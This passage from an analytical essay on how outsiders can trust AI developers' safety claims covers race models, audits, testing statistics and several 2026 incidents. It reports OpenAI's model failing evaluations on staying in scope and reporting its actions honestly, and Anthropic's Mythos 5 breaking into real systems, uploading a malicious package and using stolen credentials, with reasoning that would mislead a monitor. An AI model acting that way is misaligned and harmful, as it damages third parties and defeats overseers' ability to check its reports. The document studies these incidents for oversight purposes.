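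For example, suppose there are ten firms, ρ is 0.5, and each firm wants a total safety level of 30. A unit of training costs a firm 4 and the provider 1. If the provider does *n* units of training, the firms save 40√*n* in total, and bargaining gives the provider half of that. The provider earns the most at *n* = 100, although *n* = 400 would be best for the industry as a whole. Each firm still reaches 30 by doing more training itself, but the industry spends about 100 more than necessary.

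By contrast, Tsoy found that competition between the firms generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because each wants lower costs than its rivals.

Firms in the model know how much the provider has invested before they agree on a fee, but real customers often have to rely on a system card. The table extends the example to customers who see only a claim. Level 1 is the provider's starting point and costs it nothing extra.

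| What the firms know or believe | Provider's training | Each firm adds | Each firm's total safety | Provider's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They can see the provider's training | 100 | 20 | 30 | 101 |
| They believe a false claim of 100 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 200 |
| They believe no claim at all | 1 | 29 | 30 | 20 |

The false claim nearly doubles the provider's profit. It also makes the product less safe, because the firms add too little training of their own. If accidents are inversely proportional to total safety, they will rise by 43%. Firms that understand the provider's incentive to lie will ignore all claims, and then even an honest provider has no reason to invest. It would be better off paying up to 81 to make its training visible.

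Customers who suffer accidents eventually learn which providers to avoid, but slowly when accidents are rare. Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophes, whose victims may never have bought anything from the provider or its customers. Economists call it a market failure when buyers and sellers ignore costs that fall on other people, or when buyers cannot judge what they are buying. The second problem is a particular concern with AI. The *International AI Safety Report* says that evidence about AI risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess, and that testing before release has become less reliable.

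### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer that wants people to believe its claims can do something too expensive for a less careful company to copy. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) said the model was due in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company confirmed the decision after a *Wall Street Journal* story.

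Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*). One measured whether it stayed within its authorised task, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

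The decision probably cost OpenAI some sales, but it is hard to say how many. Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models the week before. OpenAI therefore had new products to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Whether a careless company would have done the same depends on figures that OpenAI has not published. Suppose a release carries a 20% risk of a serious accident that would cost the company 300 and other people another 300. A careful company, which counts everyone's losses, expects to lose 120, while a careless one, which counts only its own, expects to lose 60. If the model would earn 100, only the careful company will shelve it, so shelving it is good evidence that the company is careful. If the model would earn 40, both companies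 will shelve it, and outsiders can't use the decision to tell them apart.

OpenAI's expected loss may have been unusually high at the time. According to Kobie, the company had admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Even a company that cared only about its reputation would have had a strong reason to avoid another incident. A company could also use safety as an excuse for cancelling a model that was simply disappointing, although Gangwar said people had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement.

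Outsiders could confirm that the model did not appear in October, but they could not run the two evaluations it failed or find out whether OpenAI would have released it with the same scores a few months earlier. The cancellation is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's standard is high enough. It is moderate evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, because a company with no such tests would never have found a reason to cancel.

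### Anthropic corrects its own account

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The company described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour, because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning.

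In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The company now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database.

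To test whether the model had really been confused, Anthropic restarted it from points in the middle of the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Anthropic admitted that its tests before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this serious. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would also have missed the incident, because it would have concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real.

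Publishing this was damaging for a company preparing to sell shares. But some disclosure was hard to avoid, because the affected organisations knew about the break-ins once Anthropic had notified them, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute had separately reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 on 4 August. Nobody outside the company could have forced it to replace a flattering explanation with a less flattering one, so the correction is better evidence of candour than the original announcement.

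A less careful company could have written a similar essay about incidents that were already public without disclosing others. Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can check Anthropic's interpretation of it but not whether the company left out a worse incident. Anthropic said it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, but readers could not verify this.

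The hardest part to imitate is the access that Anthropic promised to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. Suppose a company gains 10 from the good publicity of such an offer but loses 50 if investigators find a worse incident it is hiding, which they have a 50% chance of doing. A company with nothing to hide gains 10, while one hiding such an incident expects to lose 15.

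The access was useful even before METR reported anything. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, which the company found after gathering more transcripts to share with METR. However, the initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and METR can extend it only if Anthropic agrees.

### An error that pays in either direction

The comparison with weapons fails in one important respect, because an AI developer may want customers to think that its model is very capable and regulators to think that it is not capable enough to be dangerous, even though the same skill may make it both useful and dangerous. A missile-defence contractor that wants a production order gains nothing from a test that makes its interceptor look weak. States sometimes hide a weapon's strength from their enemies, but they do not need to make it look harmless before they can use it.

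A high score for hacking can attract security companies as customers, but it may also require expensive safeguards. Because OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it had to protect the model during development as well as after release, and it said that monitoring the released model took significant computing power. Suppose a rating just above a threshold requires safeguards that cost 20. If the publicity from that rating is worth 5, the company is better off by 15 if it scores just below the threshold. If the publicity is worth 30, the company is better off by 10 if it scores just above.

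A sceptic can reasonably discount a success rate from scripted missile tests because the contractor's interest is clear. An AI company's score on tests of a model's dangerous abilities can't be corrected so simply. Outsiders can learn more by comparing how the company ran its different tests. If it gave the model the best tools and many attempts on a benchmark it advertises, but basic tools and few attempts on a test of dangerous ability, the low score on the second test may reflect the company's limited effort more than the model's limited ability.

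## What rivals believe in the AI race

Rival developers and governments also read system cards and launch announcements. A company that thinks it is a year ahead has time for another month of safety tests, but it may skip them if it expects a competitor to launch next week. How much risk a developer accepts can therefore depend on who it thinks is ahead, even if it is wrong.

### A model in which care costs speed

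*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

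Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team considers losing as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1 and doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0.

The winner's safety level depends on what the teams know about each other. In the table, Δ is the winner's lead in capability over the next team, and no safety level can exceed 1.

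| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | With two teams and *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| nobody's capability, not even its own | µ/(*ne*) | µ/2 |
| only its own capability | *c*/(*ne* − *e* + 1) | *c*/2 |
| every team's capability | Δ/*e* | Δ |

When nobody knows anything, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so its expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it loses ε by being less safe, so its expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*ne*).

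When all teams have full information, the leader has to consider whether the team behind it will try to overtake. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so it can gain by overtaking if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore cuts its safety to Δ/*e*, the highest level at which the second team has no reason to overtake.

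### Why knowing more can be more dangerous

Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and µ = 2. The leader's capability is 1.8 and the other team's is 1.6. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, and the risk of disaster is 10%. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that its lead is only 0.2 and cuts its safety level to 0.2, which raises the risk to 80%. If the other team's capability were 0.6, public information would instead reduce the risk to zero, because the leader could see that it was far ahead.

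Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk. For two teams with private information, it is (1 + *e*)²/(3µ²) if µ is at least 1 + *e*, and 1 − 2µ/(3(1 + *e*)) otherwise. With public information, and µ at least *e*, it is

1 − µ/(3*e*) + (µ − *e*)³/(3*e*µ²).

| Enmity (*e*) | Highest possible capability (µ) | Risk if nobody knows anything | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if all capabilities are public |
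|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

With *e* = 1 and µ = 2, public information makes the race safer in the half of cases where the second team has less than half the leader's capability, but more dangerous on average. A strong leader who knows only its own capability is already fairly careful, so learning that it has a large lead can improve its safety only a little, while learning that a rival is close can eliminate most of it.

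The last row shows that public information isn't always worse than private information. In this model, the race is always safest when no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own, but a real developer probably knows something about its own progress. Armstrong and colleagues replied that AI researchers know their resources but not how difficult the problem is. That may have been truer in 2013 than it is now.

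Nobody in the model can lie, but a small extension shows what a bluff might do. Suppose *e* is 0.5, the leader's capability is 1.8, and the leader believes whatever its rival claims.

- **A weak rival boasts.** Its capability is 0.6, but it claims 1.6. The leader cuts its safety from 1 to 0.4, so the risk of disaster rises from zero to 60%. The rival still loses, and its own expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.2.
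- **A strong rival hides.** Its capability is 1.6, but it claims 0.6. The leader feels secure and chooses complete safety, and the rival overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.8. The rival's payoff rises from 0.2 to nearly 0.8, and the risk of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%.

In this example, a weak team has no reason to boast to its competitor. It may still boast to investors or a legislature, and the competitor will hear about it.

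Lower enmity makes all these beliefs matter less. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the same model to study firms that promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profit. If two firms with *e* = 1 each pledged half, and considered the donations 20% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity would fall to about 0.56. A leader with a lead of 0.2 would then choose a safety level of 0.36 instead of 0.2.

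### When a small lead decides little

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their model of two states, with *k* for capability minus safety, state 1 wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. A rival with a lead of 0.2 in *k* wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

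Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that complete ignorance is at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, but they differ on openness between rivals. They find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In the case they plotted, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information becomes more dangerous above about *m* = 6. Below that, a state that sees a close rival gains too little from cutting corners to justify the risk.

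Whether openness in AI is dangerous depends partly on how much a short lead is worth. In ordinary commerce it seems to be worth little, since GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks and Anthropic stayed in business. A lead might be worth far more if it let one developer automate its research and get further and further ahead of everyone else.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with history. Sputnik publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear programme and avoided a race. During the supposed missile gap, Americans wrongly thought they were behind and built missiles quickly. These cases fit the model, but the researchers chose them, and the cases mostly show how fast states built things, not how much safety they gave up. The Manhattan Project is a closer match,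 because some of its physicists feared that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. The project went ahead partly because the US government did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein said he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known the Germans would fail.

Other models give different results for the effect of a large gap. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that is behind and not very capable does not pursue a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states that either pause or race, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. It finds that states are most likely to race when they are nearly level. Uncertainty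 about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause easier to sustain.

### Why secrecy can undermine restraint

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other, whereas real companies can slow down, watch a competitor and speed up again. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

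In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, and a company can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The companies race when the danger is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high enough. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, and each company holds back only if it believes the other will too.

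Secrecy makes that belief harder to maintain. Suppose a company can hide its progress for a time *L*, until it releases a model. If it develops at full speed during that time while its competitor develops at a fraction *g* of that speed, it gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If *g* is 0.5 and *L* is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed development. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if *L* is short enough.

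This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues because the two models describe different decisions. Someone choosing a safety level once may choose better without knowing that a rival is close, but someone who has agreed to slow down needs to know that the rival has too.

### What people did in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player represented a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid more each round, whatever the other player did.

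Each race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player's risk was that maximum multiplied by their share of Unsafe choices. Someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine would face a 40% risk.

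Neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions was confirmed. Players did not behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, compared with 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. A player's general taste for gambling did not predict their choices either.

The result in the title comes from later, exploratory analysis, and it is fragile. In the most detailed regression, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.34 (*p* = 0.048), which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. The effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant without an adjustment for the player's first-round choice. After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with lower odds of choosing Unsafe the further behind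 the player was. Players also fell behind by choosing Safe more often than their opponents, so the comparison partly reflects differences between the players themselves.

The opponent's behaviour was a better predictor. In the same regression, an opponent's Unsafe choice in the previous round multiplied the odds of a player's Unsafe choice by about 1.8 (*p* = 0.002), enough to raise a 50% chance to 65%. A report that a competitor is cutting corners may therefore lower safety more than a report that the competitor is ahead.

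Every player saw both players' true positions and choices, so the experiment provides some evidence about the effect of being behind, but no direct evidence about the effect of believing a false claim. Someone who believes a bluff will probably act as though it were true, though a suspicious player might ignore it. Generalizing from strangers playing for £2 to governments and large companies is even less certain.

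### How far behind is China?

Recent estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary by a factor of two. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

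These figures could both be right. Raschka used scores that combine many benchmarks, while Epoch AI looked at one kind of skill, and the estimates were made about seven weeks apart. A gap measured in months also jumps whenever somebody releases a model, so it may look small the day after a Chinese launch and large the day after an American one, even if the underlying research has hardly changed.

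Both estimates compare models that anyone can download with models that companies keep on their own computers, so they compare the two countries only indirectly. They also cover only models the public can use. If American laboratories' best internal models were four months ahead of their public ones, and Chinese laboratories' were one month ahead, a three-month gap between public models would mean a six-month gap between internal ones. The estimates also leave out how many chips each country has to run its models, which could matter more than a lead of a few months in model quality.

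The difference is large enough to affect behaviour in the race model. If each month of lead were worth 0.1 units of capability, and *e* were 1, a leader who believed in a three-month lead would accept a 70% risk of disaster, and one who believed in a seven-month lead would accept 30%. These numbers illustrate how much the accepted risk could depend on which honest estimate a leader happens to read. They are not forecasts, because I made up the conversion.

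### Who gains from a large or small gap

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes several American statements about the competition. President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States was "leading China, and all others". The claim to be leading gives his administration credit, and the slogan makes slowing down sound dangerous. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", which would help an American AI company whatever the size of the gap between the United States and its rivals.

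A small gap between American and Chinese AI helps American companies that want lighter regulation, because they can argue that any delay would let China pass them. It also helps Chinese developers looking for customers and investors. A large gap helps people who want the United States to slow down, because they can say that it has time to be careful. Supporters of chip export restrictions can cite a large gap as evidence that the restrictions are working, or a small one as a reason to tighten them.

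A company's claim can also become evidence in another country's debate. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, cited the plan as a reason for the United States not to pause. Wu had good commercial reasons to sound ambitious, and an announced investment is weak evidence of how close Alibaba is to succeeding.

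Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, Americans who cut corners to win that race could start the competition they fear. But Chinese intentions could change, and they are no easier for outsiders to observe than an unreleased model.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state that fears losing the race might threaten to stop the winner. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war it could not survive. Each state would hold back from seeking overwhelming power through AI because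 it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres.

The proposal's main strength is that the largest AI projects need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to damage. But the threat to damage them depends on each side judging the other's progress correctly. In nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an attack it can hardly miss, whereas under this proposal it would have to act before its rival succeeded, based on an estimate of the rival's progress.

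Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival gained overwhelming power. Sabotage would work half the time and cause a loss of 20 through retaliation and other damage. The state should sabotage the rival only if it thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the rival is about to succeed. Suppose also that 10% of rival projects are that dangerous, and that the state's spies flag 80% of the dangerous projects and 20% of the others. A flagged project still has only a 31% chance of being dangerous, so the state should not sabotage it, and a rival that knows this need not fear the threat of sabotage.

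If the loss were 200 instead, the state should attack after every alarm. It would then hit a harmless project 69% of the time, and it would still miss one dangerous project in five.

Better intelligence gathering would help, but AI is hard to measure even for its makers. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count it like planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A software improvement may give a developer a large advantage without changing anything visible in satellite photos.

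Critics can also object that sabotage may only delay a project whose owner has copied the model elsewhere, and that bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a war. A state that doubts its rival would take that risk may carry on. One that takes the threat seriously may bury its data centres or spread them out, which would make its progress harder to judge. Defenders can reply that the threat can work despite some doubt, because even a modest chance of losing a very expensive data centre may discourage a government.

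The threat would also change what developers want rivals to believe. A company that tells investors it will have superintelligence next year could invite an attack that a quieter company would avoid. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2016 model by Bas and Coe in which the estimated time until a state finishes a weapon predicts preventive war better than whether the state has a weapons programme. Exaggerating how soon a system will be ready could therefore be more dangerous than exaggerating what it can do.

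Fear may cause a crisis even without a sabotage policy. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon doubts this, because countermeasures could defeat such systems. But Rendall and colleagues warn that a state that believed it might lose its nuclear deterrent could be quicker to fire in a crisis, even if the belief was wrong.

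### The cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not reveal how the discovery worked. They had told the US government about it and consulted it about what to disclose.

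OpenAI and Anthropic said the cryptography weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than previously planned. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they would not publish their methods. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that they had also restricted access to the research.

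| Audience | What it learned | What it could check |
|---|---|---|
| US government | the weaknesses the companies reported | the methods, if the companies shared them in full |
| Organisations that use encryption | that they should move to the new standards sooner | whether the two companies move their own systems on time |
| Rival laboratories and states | that AI can find such weaknesses, and roughly where to look | nothing, unless they find the weaknesses themselves |
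| Investors and the public | that both companies have unreleased models with this ability | very little |

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing the details did little harm. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack by running the code on a weaker version of the scheme to see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to check because it only made an attack faster. In December the companies had a stronger reason for secrecy, like a state whose weapon works only while nobody understands it, but outsiders had to take more on trust.

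The companies' plan to change their own encryption is weak evidence for the discovery, because a company that had found nothing could also pay for the change and would get better security in return. The government's reaction is stronger evidence, because the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, has the expertise to recognise a false claim and had no AI model to sell. On 2 December the NSA advised an immediate move to the new standards. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a private effort by the agency to slow the laboratories' work.

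The reassurance deserves the same scrutiny as the warning. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that the government and the companies coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled financial markets. Johnson, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), took the joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe was imminent. The statement may be such a sign, but outsiders could not check it either, and everyone involved had a reason to calm people down.

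The most useful information for rivals may have been that the companies had found a weakness at all. Suppose a foreign laboratory would value such a weakness at 100, a search would cost 10, and the laboratory had put the chance of success at 5%. The expected value of searching was 5, less than the cost. If the announcement raised the laboratory's estimate to 30%, the expected value would be 30, three times the cost. The companies pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs", which is a good reason to warn defenders early, but by doing so they also revealed to those other laboratories that there was something to find.

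## How to check a claim without trusting its maker

Few people outside the two companies and the US government could check the cryptography announcement, because publishing the proof would have helped attackers. Most claims about weapons and AI models have a milder version of the same problem. The usual solution is to let an outsider examine the evidence on everyone else's behalf, which helps only if the outsider would notice a failure and could tell somebody about it.

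### What makes an outside check informative

The tester should choose the conditions, because the owner knows where a system is weak. The scientists who reviewed TRW's missile-defence software for the Pentagon got the same results as the company, but they worked from flight data that the companies had already selected.

Testers also need access to both files and people. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. He also thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team.

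But close access can weaken independence. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with similar access to the companies' own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because people find it hard to criticise colleagues they drink with on Fridays. Rotating the evaluators would reduce the problem, but each new team would have to learn how the company works.

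Money, like friendship, can bias an auditor. An auditor who fails a client may lose next year's fee to a more lenient competitor. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, warns that careless auditors can undercut careful ones unless there are rules.

Finally, the tester must be free to publish failures. Suppose half of all systems are sound, and an audit passes 90% of sound systems and 20% of unsound ones. A system that passes one audit then has an 82% chance of being sound. But if the developer can secretly hire three auditors and publish only the best report, an unsound system has a 49% chance of getting at least one pass, and a system with a published pass has only a 67% chance of being sound. Amodei's proposal would let evaluators publish, but Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information,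 though not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial.

Unlike a missile, an AI model may respond differently depending on who seems to be testing it. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. Auditors should therefore do some of their testing while posing as ordinary customers.

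### The Pentagon's independent testers

In 1983, the year of the first Homing Overlay flights, Congress created an office to check weapons tests. The president appoints and the Senate confirms its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The armed services still run the tests, but the director approves the test plans for major weapons and reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. Contractors' employees may take part in the tests only by doing jobs they would also do in a war.

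A major weapon normally can't go into full production until it has been through realistic tests and the director has reported on them. The report must cover whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The law lets the Pentagon buy a weapon that did badly, but makes the purchase harder to defend.

The ground-based missile defence went into service without having to meet this rule. In January 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld exempted the Missile Defense Agency from the usual process for setting requirements and passing milestones. The agency could then install interceptors while the system was formally still in development, so the system never reached the production decision that triggers the rule. That December, President Bush ordered the first interceptors to be ready by 2004. The first one went into its silo in Alaska in July 2004,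 and the operational type did not hit a target until September 2006.

There was a reasonable argument for the exemption. North Korea had tested a long-range rocket in 1998, and a defence that might work is better than none. A leader who knew the interceptors were unproven could have treated them as a last resort. But deployment also suggested to everyone else that the system was ready, and it put any undiscovered fault, such as the vibration that caused the December 2010 miss, into more interceptors.

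The testing office kept reporting on the system, but it could no longer make the Pentagon wait, which had been its most useful power. In May 2025, about a year before the first Golden Dome test, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, roughly half its previous size.

### How little a clean record proves

Even an honest and independent tester can run only so many tests. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

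1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is close to 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 30. A system with a failure rate above that limit would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all the trials without a failure.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
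| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The row for four trials applies to the ground-based system's unbroken run of hits since 2014. These are encouraging, but by themselves they can't rule out a system that misses half the time. Engineers who understand why earlier interceptors failed have other evidence, so they may reasonably be more confident than the table suggests.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose an AI developer runs 300 tests, made up of ten small variations on each of 30 situations. If the model nearly always handles all ten variations the same way, the developer has learned about as much as from 30 trials, and the upper limit is closer to 10% than to 1%.

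An adversary looks for the cases the tester missed. Suppose a safeguard always fails in one situation in a thousand and never in the others. A tester who tries 300 situations at random has a 74% chance of seeing no failure. An attacker who searches patiently will find a bad situation and then use it every time, so for that attacker the failure rate is 100%. Random trials are a good way to estimate how often a safeguard will fail by accident, but testing a claim about attacks requires testers who search as hard as the attackers would.

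### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

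webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the four layers of control that each company promised. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in both training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. These controls must also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee receives everyone's reports.

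The second layer depends on the others. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such warnings would be harder to ignore if a board committee heard them directly from the people who raise them.

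The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duties or penalties, and the companies don't have to publish what the auditors find. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

The outside audit is the part of the accord that matters most to people who distrust the companies, but its terms are vague. Desai (2026) argued in *the giant loophole in the White House AI deal* that the text doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to examine only a few controls, including some it had helped to design, and customers might take a favourable report as approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but anyone can confirm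 the omissions by reading the text.

No audit under the accord seems to have taken place by early December. Officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Outsiders do examine models under other arrangements, such as METR's agreement with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute's tests.

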